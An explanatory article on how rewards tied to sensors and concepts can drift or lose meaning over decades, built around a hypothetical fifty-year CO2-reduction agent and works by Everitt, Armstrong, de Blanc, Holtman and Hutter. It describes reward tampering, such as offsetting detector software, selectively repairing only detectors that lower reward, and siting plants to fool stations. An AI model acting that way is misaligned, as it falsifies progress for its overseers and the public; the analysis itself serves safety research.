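# Rewards defined through sensors and concepts that degrade or change meaning over decades

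## What a reward refers to and how the link can break

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number called the reward. The program and its means of acting make up the agent. Designers choose the reward so that a high total goes with doing the intended job well, such as points for winning a game or a lower energy bill for running a building well. An agent in the physical world has sensors, which turn physical states into readings, and software that turns those readings into reward, so it never observes the job directly. The referent of a reward is the thing in the world that the designers intend it to represent, not the reading or symbol that stands for that thing.

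The link between a reward and what it refers to weakens over decades as sensors age, their surroundings change, and the agent's own picture of the world changes with learning. An agent can then follow its reward exactly and no longer do what its designers meant, even if its learning algorithm works correctly. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Only the observed reward affects what the agent learns to do.

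### A fifty-year job

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, illustrated the problem with a reward equal to minus the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the atmosphere, as measured by detectors across the Earth's surface. In a longer-running version of this example, a group of governments sets an agent to lower atmospheric CO2 for fifty years. The agent can build capture plants, plant forests, bargain with power companies and maintain its own equipment. Each day its reward is minus the average reading of the detector network. The reward's referent is the amount of CO2 in the whole atmosphere.

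Silver and Sutton (2025) propose rewards of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that the next generation of agents will learn mostly from their own experience over long periods, with rewards based on measured quantities rather than a human's judgment of each action. One of their examples is a science agent that aims to reduce global warming and has a reward based on observed CO2 levels. They also suggest giving such agents a world model, which predicts the effects of the agent's actions on the world and on the agent's reward, and continually correcting that model from experience.

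The average surface concentration of carbon dioxide in 2025 was 426.8 parts per million (ppm), based on observations at 179 stations (Enerdata, *WMO reports record greenhouse gas concentrations in 2025*, 2026). Over the past decade, it rose by an average of 2.6 ppm a year (CBS News, *Greenhouse gas levels set records in 2025, U.N. says, expressing alarm*). A measurement error of a few ppm therefore equals a year or more of the rise that the agent has to reverse.

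### Four ways for the link to break

The detectors can drift. Many CO2 detectors shine infrared light through a sample of air; the gas absorbs some of it, and the concentration follows from how much light arrives at the far end. The lamp dims with age, as *Statistical Study of Sensor Data and Investigation of ML-based Calibration Algorithms* (2025) explains, and unless someone compensates for this the readings slide. A simple equation describes the result:

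reading = true value + noise + slowly growing bias

or, for detector *i* at time *t*, yᵢ(t) = x(t) + εᵢ(t) + bᵢ(t), leaving aside that the air differs a little from place to place. The noise ε jumps around zero from one measurement to the next, while the bias b creeps. Averaging deals with the noise because independent errors cancel. If each detector's noise has a typical size of 10 ppm, the average of 400 detectors has a typical error of 10/√400, or half a ppm. Errors that lean the same way have nothing to cancel against. Suppose the typical detector loses half a ppm a year. After twenty years the average reads 10 ppm too low, nearly four years' worth of the recent rise, and it does so whether the network has 400 detectors or 40,000.

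Real networks fall somewhere in between. Yang, Bohlin and Oechtering (2024), in *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?*, studied low-cost infrared CO2 sensors that stood beside a high-accuracy instrument at a Swiss monitoring station from 2017 to 2019, with the sensors' automatic correction switched off. The twelve sensors with enough data drifted very differently, so part of the bias in a network would cancel too. The drift they share would remain, and detectors of the same make, with the same kind of lamp, probably share a good deal. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, similarly point out that most learning methods allow for a noisy reward, and that a reward that is off in a consistent direction is a harder problem.

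If the agent's actions don't affect the bias, drift shifts the reward of every plan by the same amount, and the plan with the lowest true CO2 still gets the highest reward. But drift can do damage in other ways. An agent that learns from past reward, and that changed its methods in year ten, will credit the new methods with a fall in readings that drift caused. If the reward has a threshold, such as a bonus for readings below 400 ppm, the agent gets the bonus before true CO2 has fallen that far. And an agent that decides which detectors to service and which to retire has some control over the bias.

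Even if every detector stays perfect, the average is still only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and the link between proxy and target can weaken (proxy decay). CO2 mixes through the atmosphere, so a surface average from well-placed stations is a decent proxy today. It would become a worse one if the agent's capture plants stood upwind of the stations. In a plain average over 179 stations, a CO2 concentration 13 ppm lower around 36 of them would offset a year of global increase. This can happen without anyone, including the agent, intending it. The agent tries various sites, gets more reward from the ones near detectors, and builds more there.

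*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The amount of bleach it uses is a fair sign of how much it cleans, until someone rewards it for using bleach and it pours the bleach down the drain. Armstrong's explanation, in *Reward splintering for AI design*, is that most descriptive labels name a set of features that happen to occur together. A powerful agent's own policy can stop those features from occurring together.

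To avoid this, designers might compute the reward from the agent's best estimate of how much CO2 the atmosphere holds, instead of from raw readings. But that estimate is part of the agent's world model, which changes over time. Suppose the first model treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box with a single number for its CO2. Twenty years later, the agent has a far more detailed model with no such box, and it is considering whether to release a fine dust that binds CO2 while floating in the air. The old definition doesn't settle whether the bound CO2 counts, because that question didn't arise in the one-box model. An agent's ontology is the set of objects, properties and states from which it builds its model. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal makes sense in the old ontology but is undefined in the new one. Armstrong uses the term reward splintering for cases where the old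 reward has several natural extensions that conflict. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he compares such breakdowns to what happened when physics dropped the ether, the medium that physicists once thought light travelled through.

A reward function can break when the format of its input changes. Everitt and colleagues describe a reward function that takes the agent's belief about two possible states as a pair of numbers. If one version of the world model represents 90% confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour.

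Finally, the agent can adjust the readings itself. It leaves x alone and chooses b in the drift equation. An offset of minus 50 ppm in the network's software could, within an afternoon, cancel nineteen years of rise at the recent rate. This is reward tampering, which means raising the reward signal by altering the process that produces it instead of bringing about what the designers wanted. Some physical device has to compute any reward, however abstract, and Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent with broad enough reach can access that device. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives formal conditions under which controlling the reward channel is strictly better for the agent than doing the task.

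Everitt and colleagues define tampering with a reward's inputs as changing the relation between the world and the reading beyond the intended range of variation. Some change is acceptable, since an agent with a camera alters that relation whenever it turns its head. An agent whose reward depends on a CO2 detector alters it whenever it recalibrates the detector to correct for wear, so it could tamper through calibration.

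### Drifting perception and drifting reward

Engineers have good methods for machines with failing sensors, but most of these methods address cases where the agent's perception drifts while its reward stays correct. The reward can also drift, and that calls for different remedies. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two cases in their notation, with one observation for the agent and another for the reward function, but then assume for simplicity that the two observations are the same.

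*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) tests controllers on a system whose physics stays fixed while the mapping from its true state to its measurements drifts from step 300 onward. A conventional controller relies on the biased measurements and keeps missing its target. The paper's own controller corrects the bias by updating its model in bounded steps once the drift begins. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), simulated robots with a shifted sensor reading could not move at all with learning switched off, but two versions recovered close to their original performance with it on. In both experiments, the measure of success stayed correct throughout, and only the machine's information about its own situation was wrong.

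The CO2 agent, by contrast, gets both its picture of the atmosphere and its reward from the same detectors. When the readings drift down by 10 ppm, the air looks cleaner to the agent and its reward goes up, so no low reward prompts a correction. If the agent had a separate satellite for planning and only the satellite drifted, it would plan badly, the detectors would register the extra CO2, and its reward would fall, giving it a reason to repair the satellite. If only the detectors drifted, the agent could see from the satellite what the CO2 was doing, but its reward would give it no reason to act on that information.

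Sharing one set of observations gives an agent some reason not to fake its readings because, as Everitt and colleagues note, it would also lose the information in them. Separate channels make drift easier to notice, but they remove this reason not to tamper.

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes virtual drift, in which the observations change, from real drift, in which the same action in the same circumstances begins to earn a different reward. In its example, a robot gets ten points for touching a certain object and is later punished for touching it. The robot should adapt because the task has changed. These terms can mislead, because a reward computed from ageing detectors can also undergo real drift while the intended task stays the same. An agent that is good at adapting will then adapt to the broken detectors.

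### Fifty years without anyone checking

People catch many bad rewards today by watching what the agent does. Amodei and colleagues expect that developers of fairly simple systems can correct such problems as they go, without too much harm, but that the problems may grow more severe for agents that act over longer timescales. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, calls this practice the usual agent debugging loop. For example, if a boat in a racing game collects points by spinning in circles, the programmers edit the reward. Byrnes expects the loop to fail once an agent can plan around the programmers. Silver and Sutton rely on human feedback to adjust the reward over time. The CO2 agent is left alone for fifty years, with nobody to edit its reward or give it feedback.

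Errors from drift accumulate. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) reports that low-cost metal-oxide air-pollution sensors last no more than a year and a half on average, and that their drift is poorly known after some months of operation. Infrared CO2 detectors last longer, but even if each lasted ten years, the network would need four complete replacements. Unless someone brings in an outside standard, each generation is calibrated against the worn one it replaces, and four errors of 2 ppm in the same direction add up to 8 ppm. The siting problem compounds in a similar way. Every capture plant built near a detector makes the next one there look like a better investment, and no surveyor checks why the stations and the plants are in the same valleys.

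Fifty years is also long enough for the agent's concepts to change. Silver and Sutton say that an agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have thought about a physical problem in Newtonian terms, and one trained on reasoning from 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. They want agents that can get past such inherited frameworks. An agent that does so with nobody to consult has to decide for itself what the old words refer to. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong thinks that consulting people would eventually stop helping even if they were available, because a capable enough agent can predict how they would answer each possible question, and so chooses its reward by choosing its question.

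Tampering also becomes more worthwhile as the agent's horizon lengthens. Breaking into the detector software takes effort once, and the false readings then produce reward every day. An inspection next month would limit the gain to a month of reward, whereas with no inspection for fifty years the agent would collect some 18,000 days of it. Amodei and colleagues observe that an agent that has found such an easy source of reward won't be inclined to stop.

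### Five views on keeping the link

The simplest proposal is to define the reward by the sensor readings and hold those few inputs fixed while the rest of the world model changes. Other researchers accept that the definition will have to change, and want the agent to use an explicit rule to translate it from each old model into the new one. Some hope to make translation easier by tying the reward to categories that different good models of the world would share. Armstrong's approach treats the original reward as evidence about what people wanted, so that the agent becomes cautious when the evidence fits several conflicting goals. The last proposal is to have the agent calibrate its sensors against an object or phenomenon of known value that it cannot alter, called a reference standard.

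## Defining the reward by sensor readings

Suppose an agent's reward is minus the average of its CO2 detectors' readings. The agent can replace a one-box model of the atmosphere with a far more detailed one without translating the reward, because the detectors keep sending the same kind of number and the definition doesn't mention the atmosphere. The definition also covers every situation the agent could meet. A reward for lowering "the CO2 in the atmosphere" doesn't specify whether CO2 bound to floating dust counts. If the reward depends only on the readings, an agent that releases the dust gets whatever reward the readings determine, though the designers may not like the result.

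### AIXI

AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is an extreme case of this idea. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter (2003) has the agent and its environment take turns. In cycle *k*, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an input with two parts, an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The agent's task is to maximize the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ over a lifetime of *m* cycles.

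AIXI starts out not knowing its environment, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs. Each program takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards. A program *q* that is ℓ(q) bits long has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. AIXI drops a program once its output conflicts with the inputs so far, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains. It then scores each plan by adding up over the surviving programs:

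score of a plan = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total future reward if *q* is the true environment)

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) identifies the main problem with AIXI as the fact that no computer can carry out this calculation. AIXI is still a clear model of what happens when an agent changes its theory of physics. Suppose the best program for the CO2 agent's data contains a one-box atmosphere, until a surprising reading rules it out and a longer program with winds, clouds and dust becomes the best. Both programs output rewards in the same format, so AIXI can score plans under either one, and its algorithm doesn't treat the change as a special case.

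*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) explains why a designer might define reward by sensor readings. The set of possible input sequences is a part of the agent's ontology that stays the same when the agent's theories change, because designers fix it when they build the agent. They can also leave room for sensors that nobody has invented yet. Hutter notes that a large enough input format serves every purpose and the agent can learn to decode its inputs.

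### Holtman's rule for real machines

Koen Holtman, who works on safe designs for advanced agents, gave Armstrong similar advice for systems that engineers could build. The reward should refer only to symbols that will remain in every improved version of the model. To be safe, these symbols should directly represent readings from physical sensors connected to the agent's computer, or commands to its actuators, such as motors and valves.

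Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) turns this into a condition that a learning system has to meet. One function, sr, extracts the sensor readings from the real world state, and another, srp, extracts the corresponding readings from the state of the agent's model. For every starting state and every action, the two sets of readings must approximately agree, both now and one step later. The reward function uses only the readings that srp extracts from the model. The rest of the model can be close to a black box, and the designers never have to find the part that represents the atmosphere.

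A major advantage of this condition is that engineers can keep checking it against new readings. If the model predicts 398 ppm for tomorrow and the detectors report 405, an engineer can see that something is wrong without understanding the model. However, agreement with past readings is not enough. Holtman points out that a giant lookup table of everything observed so far would match the record perfectly while ignoring the agent's actions. Such a table would reproduce twenty years of CO2 data but would not help predict the effect of a new capture plant. Designers therefore also need a learning method that prefers compact models, and preferably a record that includes some random actions.

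### Pictures of diamonds

De Blanc finds the sensor approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. De Blanc would rather put the goal into the agent's utility function, which assigns a value to each state of its model, than leave it in an external system that the agent may try to manipulate.

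The designers of a diamond maximizer, an agent built to create as much diamond as possible, could reward it for webcam images of diamonds. The agent could then earn full reward by holding a photograph of a diamond in front of the webcam. Rewarding AIXI for the diamonds themselves is difficult because, as Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains, there is no general rule for finding diamonds or carbon atoms inside an arbitrary program that predicts the agent's inputs well. Ignoring what goes on inside its programs spares AIXI an ontological crisis, but it also prevents AIXI from having a goal about anything outside its inputs.

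Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an agent with a sensor that counts paperclips and sends the count to an input register, a small store in the agent's computer. The reward makes the agent maximize the value in that register. It can do this by making paperclips, altering the counter, or altering its own computer to put high numbers directly in the register. Altering the computer could also damage any safety software on it. Because a faked count could be as large as 10^10000, tampering would look attractive to the agent even with a 1% chance of success.

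Hutter grants that AIXI might hack into its own reward feedback, but expects it to resist in most cases, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking is unlikely to help its long-term survival. That seems a weak protection for the CO2 agent. An offset in the detector software wouldn't shorten the agent's life, and AIXI maximizes reward, so survival matters only as a means to it.

### New detectors in year twenty

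An honest agent also has problems with a reward defined by sensor readings. Suppose that after twenty years the agent has brought the true CO2 concentration down to 400 ppm. Each detector's readings have drifted down by half a ppm a year, so the detectors now read 390. They are wearing out, and the manufacturer has stopped making them. The replacement model reads 403 when the true concentration is 400 ppm, and it responds 5% more strongly to any change in concentration. Like the old detectors, it sends a single number in ppm, so the input format doesn't change.

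The simplest policy is to install the new detectors and use their readings directly. The daily reward then falls from −390 to −403 overnight, although the air hasn't changed. The 13 ppm difference equals five years of rise at the recent rate. An agent that learns from reward may attribute the drop to whatever else it did that week. If an agent can predict the drop, it has a reason to keep the worn detectors running as long as possible.

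Alternatively, a technician could run both models side by side for a month, find the difference of 13 ppm, and subtract it from all future readings. The reward then continues smoothly, but the new readings have the same 10 ppm error as the old ones. The two models also match only near 400 ppm, where the technician compared them. If the agent later brings the true concentration down to 350 ppm, the adjusted new detectors will read 337.5, whereas the old ones, with no further drift, would have read 340. Because of the choice of supplier, the agent receives 5% more reward for each ppm it removes from year twenty on.

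The technician could instead test both models against a reference standard, a gas of known concentration. The test would show that the new detectors read 3 ppm too high and the old ones 10 ppm too low. Someone would still have to decide how to handle the past readings, because correcting only the new ones would not undo whatever the agent wrongly learned from twenty years of drift.

AIXI would accept any of these policies, because each produces valid inputs. The fixed format guarantees that the agent always has a reward to maximize, but doesn't determine how a reading from year nineteen corresponds to one from year twenty-one. De Blanc's mathematics assumes a fixed set of sensor symbols, and the paper lists sensor replacement among the problems it leaves for others.

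### Bridgman's pressure gauges

The physicist Percy Bridgman had a similar problem in the laboratory when he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that every existing gauge broke down at such pressures. Each new record required a new way of measuring and a reason for calling the result "pressure".

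Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, proposed that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, later called operationalism, the length of a table is what you get by laying a measuring rod along it in the prescribed way. Bridgman's motive resembles that of the sensor approach. Einstein had shown that nothing in nature corresponded to Newton's absolute time, and Bridgman wanted physics never to need such a revolution again. If physicists defined their concepts by what they do and observe, no later theory could make those concepts meaningless.

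The standard objection is that a new instrument would then mean a new concept. *Operationism again*, a later contribution to the debate, traces this objection to L. J. Russell in 1928. Length by ruler, length by triangulation and length by radar would be entirely distinct concepts. The philosopher Carl Hempel complained that concepts would multiply endlessly, depriving science of the simple, unified account it aims for. Bridgman had largely accepted the premise, writing that different sets of operations strictly ought to have different names. On this view, the CO2 agent's goal for the first twenty years was low readings on the old detectors. Once those are gone, the agent needs a new goal, and the old definition doesn't specify one.

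Bridgman did allow physicists to keep the old name if the new operations gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. The technician's month of side-by-side readings applies this test. It works well when the old instrument is still accurate, like a ruler used to check a laser. But if the old instrument is worn, a new one matched to it will reproduce the errors caused by the wear.

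A more serious objection builds on the philosopher Donald Gillies's observation, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if a method of measurement defines a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the method is valid. If "CO2 concentration" just means the detectors' average, then a reading of 390 is correct by definition, and the detectors cannot drift. The drift equation requires a true value *x* as well as a reading *y*, so anyone who worries about drift already assumes that the reward is about something other than readings.

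A defender of the sensor approach can admit this and defend a more modest position. Bridgman later conceded that equating meanings with operations went too far, and later psychologists treated operational definitions as provisional tools for studying something beyond the definitions themselves. Similarly, designers can use sensor readings to define what the agent maximizes while people keep track of what the readings are supposed to show. This gives the agent a stable goal, but it requires people to stay involved.

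### Faults that engineers can find

The best reply to these objections is that a bad sensor is an ordinary engineering problem. A technician can take a detector off its mast, feed it a known gas and measure the error. A bad translation between world models is much harder to catch. Suppose the agent's new model counts dust-bound CO2 as removed, against its designers' wishes. The agent may still predict every sensor reading correctly, and no instrument would detect the mistake, because it lies in what the agent values rather than in what it expects to observe.

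Holtman also suggests several engineering remedies for tampering, the first of which is to cap the reward. If the paperclip agent could never plausibly make more than 5,000 clips in one time step, the designers can ignore any count above 5,000, so the agent no longer has a reason to pursue a small chance of an astronomical count. For the CO2 agent, the designers could stop increasing the reward once readings fall below 280 ppm, roughly the pre-industrial level. This would be of limited help, because a faked reading of 280 ppm would still earn the maximum reward.

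Holtman therefore adds burglar alarms around the sensor and the computer, with a penalty for setting them off. If B is the most that an agent could gain by tampering and the penalty is 200 × B, then even a plan with a 99% chance of evading the alarms has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 200B = 2B, twice the largest possible gain. Raising the penalty much further can backfire, because the agent may divert resources into defending the protected zones, which could endanger bystanders. The calculation also depends on how accurately the agent models the alarms.

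These measures are poorly suited to fifty years of unattended operation. Drift inside the protected zone doesn't set off the alarm, but repairs do, so someone has to switch it off whenever a detector needs servicing and distinguish repairs from break-ins. Holtman also acknowledges that it is hard to choose a cap that suits the agent's whole lifetime, and proposes a terminal through which people can update the cap.

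Hutter argues that a robot will look after its own hardware because malfunctions lower its reward. That holds for a flat battery or a CO2 detector that reads too high, but the agent has no such reason to repair a detector that reads too low. If half the detectors in a network have drifted up by 5 ppm and half down by 5 ppm, the average is still right. If the agent then repairs only the ones that lower its reward, the average ends up 2.5 ppm too low, which hides about a year of rise in CO2 even though no reading was faked. The agent also cannot rely on its rewards to expose the error. In the corrupt reward model of Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that sees only rewards cannot always tell which are false.

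The advantage of the sensor approach therefore depends on who is there to use it. In a factory where technicians test the instruments every year, defining the reward by readings is probably better, because the technicians can find its faults with tools they already have. The CO2 agent's designers, by contrast, would have to write the rule for matching old detectors to new ones before they leave, without knowing what the new ones will be like. Such a rule is still a translation, but between two instruments that the agent can at least compare side by side.

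## Translating the reward when the world model changes

Designers can define the reward over the world instead of over sensor readings, and have the agent translate the definition each time it replaces its world model. The CO2 agent's reward would then be minus the amount of atmospheric CO2 in its model, and the detectors would only provide evidence about that amount. This gives the agent a reason to keep its detectors accurate, because a bad detector leads to worse plans and no extra reward. An offset in the detector software would lower the readings, but an agent that knew about the offset would not conclude that CO2 had fallen.

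The drawback of this approach is that the agent can face an ontological crisis. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It starts with a model based on classical physics, where temperature depends on how atoms move, and then switches to one based on quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent cannot evaluate any plan until something connects the old terms to the new ones.

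Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that such crises vary widely in difficulty. The easiest have a bridge law, a rule that equates a category in one model with a category in another, as physics equates heat with the motion of molecules. If the CO2 agent replaces its one-box atmosphere with a thousand smaller boxes, the bridge law is to add up the CO2 in all of them. Crises are harder when one old category covers several different things in the new model. Pain, for example, may take different physical forms in humans and chimpanzees. In the CO2 case, free gas and gas bound to floating dust could both count as the old "CO2 in the atmosphere". A person can write a bridge law by hand for a change they foresee, but an agent left alone for fifty years needs a way to find its own.

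### Matching two models by their predictions

De Blanc proposes such a procedure for finite state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model enters a new state that depends partly on chance, and that state produces a sensor symbol. Two kinds of matrix describe a model with *n* states:

- For each action *x*, an *n* × *n* transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state from each current state.
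- One output matrix A gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The agent's utility function U assigns a value to each old state, and the task is to assign values to the new states. For this the agent needs a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

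value of new state *s* = Σ φ(*r* given *s*) × U(*r*), summed over the old states *r*

If φ matches a new state 70% to an old state worth 1 and 30% to an old state worth 0, the new state is worth 0.7. Mathematicians call this composing U with φ.

The method finds φ by comparing the two models' predictions. It also uses a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. The agent can predict an action's result directly in the new model, or it can translate the current state into the old model, predict the result there and translate that back. A good pair of maps makes the two predictions agree, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction. Both models should also predict the same sensor symbols, so A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. Computer scientists call this kind of two-way simulation a bisimulation.

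Exact agreement is usually impossible, so the method measures the disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, this is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*i*) × log(P(*i*)/Q(*i*))

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that P makes likely. If P gives two outcomes 50% each and Q gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. If Q gives zero probability to an outcome that has nonzero probability under P, the divergence is infinite.

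For a pair of matrices, the method adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

This total does not include the utility function U. The agent first finds the best match between the two models, then translates its goal into the new one.

### A corridor with an extra location

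De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations, and it can move left or right. Its sensor distinguishes the left end, the right end and anywhere in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map φ that the program found was:

| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
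|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Old location 4 was worth 1 and the others 0, so the bottom row gives the new values directly. The agent should walk to new location 5. This agrees with common sense, although there is a weak argument for new location 4, which is as many steps from the left end as the old goal was.

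The goal lands at the right end because of the sensor. At new location 5, the new model predicts a "right end" signal with certainty. Let *p* be the probability with which φ matches this location to old location 4, the only old location that produces the same signal. The mismatch in sensor predictions is then log(1/*p*), which is zero if *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. At new location 4 the signal is "in between", so matching that location to either old end would add to the total mismatch. The sensor terms therefore match each new end to the corresponding old end, and the transition terms determine how the middle locations are matched.

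The middle of the corridor can't be translated exactly, because crossing the new corridor takes four steps and crossing the old one takes three. A step right from new location 3 always leads to new location 4, but translating into the old model and back gives that result a probability of only 36% and gives 50% to overshooting to the right end. If the goal had been to stand at old location 2, the translated goal would give full value to new location 2 and half value to new location 3. A designer might have no use for an agent at new location 3, but the method's inputs don't include the reason the designer wanted the agent at old location 2.

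### Large models and faked readings

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. If the CO2 agent divided the atmosphere into 100 boxes with ten possible CO2 levels each, its model would have 10¹⁰⁰ states, and φ would need a column for each state. Even in the corridor, the program had to start from random maps and make small changes until none improved them further. Different starts led to different maps, and the published map is the best from ten runs. An agent that stopped at a worse map might acquire a different goal.

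The paper also leaves open how to handle continuous quantities, models with time steps of different lengths, and sensor replacements, such as the CO2 agent's new detectors in year twenty.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) identifies a problem that more computing power would not fix. If someone has tampered with the sensors so that one state of the world looks like another, the total is smallest when φ matches the tampered state to the state it resembles. Suppose the new model of the corridor includes a side room with a painted wall that triggers the "right end" signal. If moving around works the same way there as at the end of the corridor, the best match for the side room is old location 4, and the agent gets full value for standing in front of the painted wall.

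The CO2 agent could make the same mistake. Suppose its old model had no state for a faulty detector. An atmosphere at 427 ppm with an offset of minus 50 ppm in the detector software would then match an old state with 377 ppm. A sudden drop of 50 ppm might fit the old model's transitions badly, but an offset that grew by a few ppm a year would fit much better. The agent's goal would then be about readings instead of the air, which is what the designers were trying to avoid. They could include detector faults in the first model, but this would protect only against the kinds of fault they thought of.

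### The diamond maximizer

A translation can also fail when the agent's sensors are accurate. Suppose the designers of the diamond maximizer want to avoid searching for diamonds inside arbitrary programs, so they allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, each with a label for its element and a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. They also fix a rule for converting the simulated light that reaches the webcam into webcam data, so the agent can compare each hypothesis with what it sees.

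This definition of diamond is exact, but the agent's hypothesis space does not include the actual universe. Real atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons, and quantum fields underlie all of these. According to Pärnpuu, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that when the agent sees evidence of subatomic particles, it will keep assuming that the world consists of atoms and treat the particles as an illusion in its input. The simplest atomic universe that fits the experiments might contain an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe around this computer, and it is hard to say what it would do in our universe as a result.

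This example bears on an objection to the idea of an ontological crisis. If an agent's utility function covers every hypothesis to which the agent gives any probability at the start, new evidence can only move probability among these hypotheses, so the agent never leaves its ontology and its goal is never undefined. On this view, a crisis happens only if someone designs the agent to discard one model and adopt another.

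The objection describes the atomic agent correctly. Its utility function never changes and is always defined, yet the agent stops caring about real diamonds. An agent that gives no probability to a universe made of quarks behaves the same as one that believes in that universe but is indifferent to everything in it. Keeping the ontology fixed therefore avoids an undefined goal but can leave the agent with a goal about an imaginary world. A more ordinary case is a CO2 agent that can never give up its one-box model of the atmosphere. If detectors in two valleys differ by 13 ppm because one valley has more capture plants, the agent has to blame the detectors and might "correct" them.

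Common sense suggests that, after discovering nuclei, the agent would do better to redefine a carbon atom as an atom whose nucleus has six protons, redefine a bond as a pair of shared electrons, and go on counting diamonds. The utility rebinding problem is to find a general rule that produces this behaviour for discoveries nobody foresaw.

One proposal is to run a search program on each new model to find objects that fit a structural description. For diamond, the program could look for objects made of six of one part and six of another, each bound to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. Another proposal is to search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, which requires a model that represents causes explicitly. A third is to rely on categories that any good model would contain, perhaps natural latents. The agent could also ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in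 the new model, and its definition of "programmer" might no longer work either.

A real agent would probably need such a rule long before it discovered new physics. It couldn't model the whole world atom by atom, so it would use coarse descriptions for most purposes and detailed ones where necessary, much as an engineer thinks about wings in one calculation and metal atoms in another. It could change how it represents diamonds simply because it found a more efficient way to do so.

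### Carbon-14

Even a successful rebinding can leave a question that physics doesn't answer, such as whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count as diamond. Ordinary carbon has six protons and six neutrons, and carbon-14 has two more neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

The atomic model had no neutrons, so the original utility function is consistent with either counting or not counting diamonds made of carbon-14. The agent can learn everything about carbon-14 and still not know which its designers would choose. A jeweller might not mind the difference, but someone who wanted the diamonds to last for a million years would. Using an automatic rule to settle the matter means making a value judgment on the designers' behalf. People face a similar question about whether a chimpanzee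 is a person, and they could not work out how much its interests should count from a complete map of its brain. Whether the dust-bound CO2 counts likewise depends on why the governments wanted less CO2 in the air.

The harm from a wrong answer depends partly on whether anyone notices it. Pärnpuu reproduces Stuart Armstrong's 2011 ranking of what a crisis can do to a utility function. Armstrong rates the danger highest when the new function resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because the change would be hard to detect. He rates a completely scrambled function as less dangerous, especially if the agent can no longer influence its own utility. That last rating seems optimistic, because an agent with only a tiny chance of influencing its utility would still have a reason to acquire resources and look for a way to do it.

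### Learning a translator

Modern world models are often neural networks that learn their internal representations from data. Nobody writes down their states, so there are no matrices to compare. In a 2021 report, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) restated the translation problem for such systems. It asked how to train a network to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that do not show in its ordinary output. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

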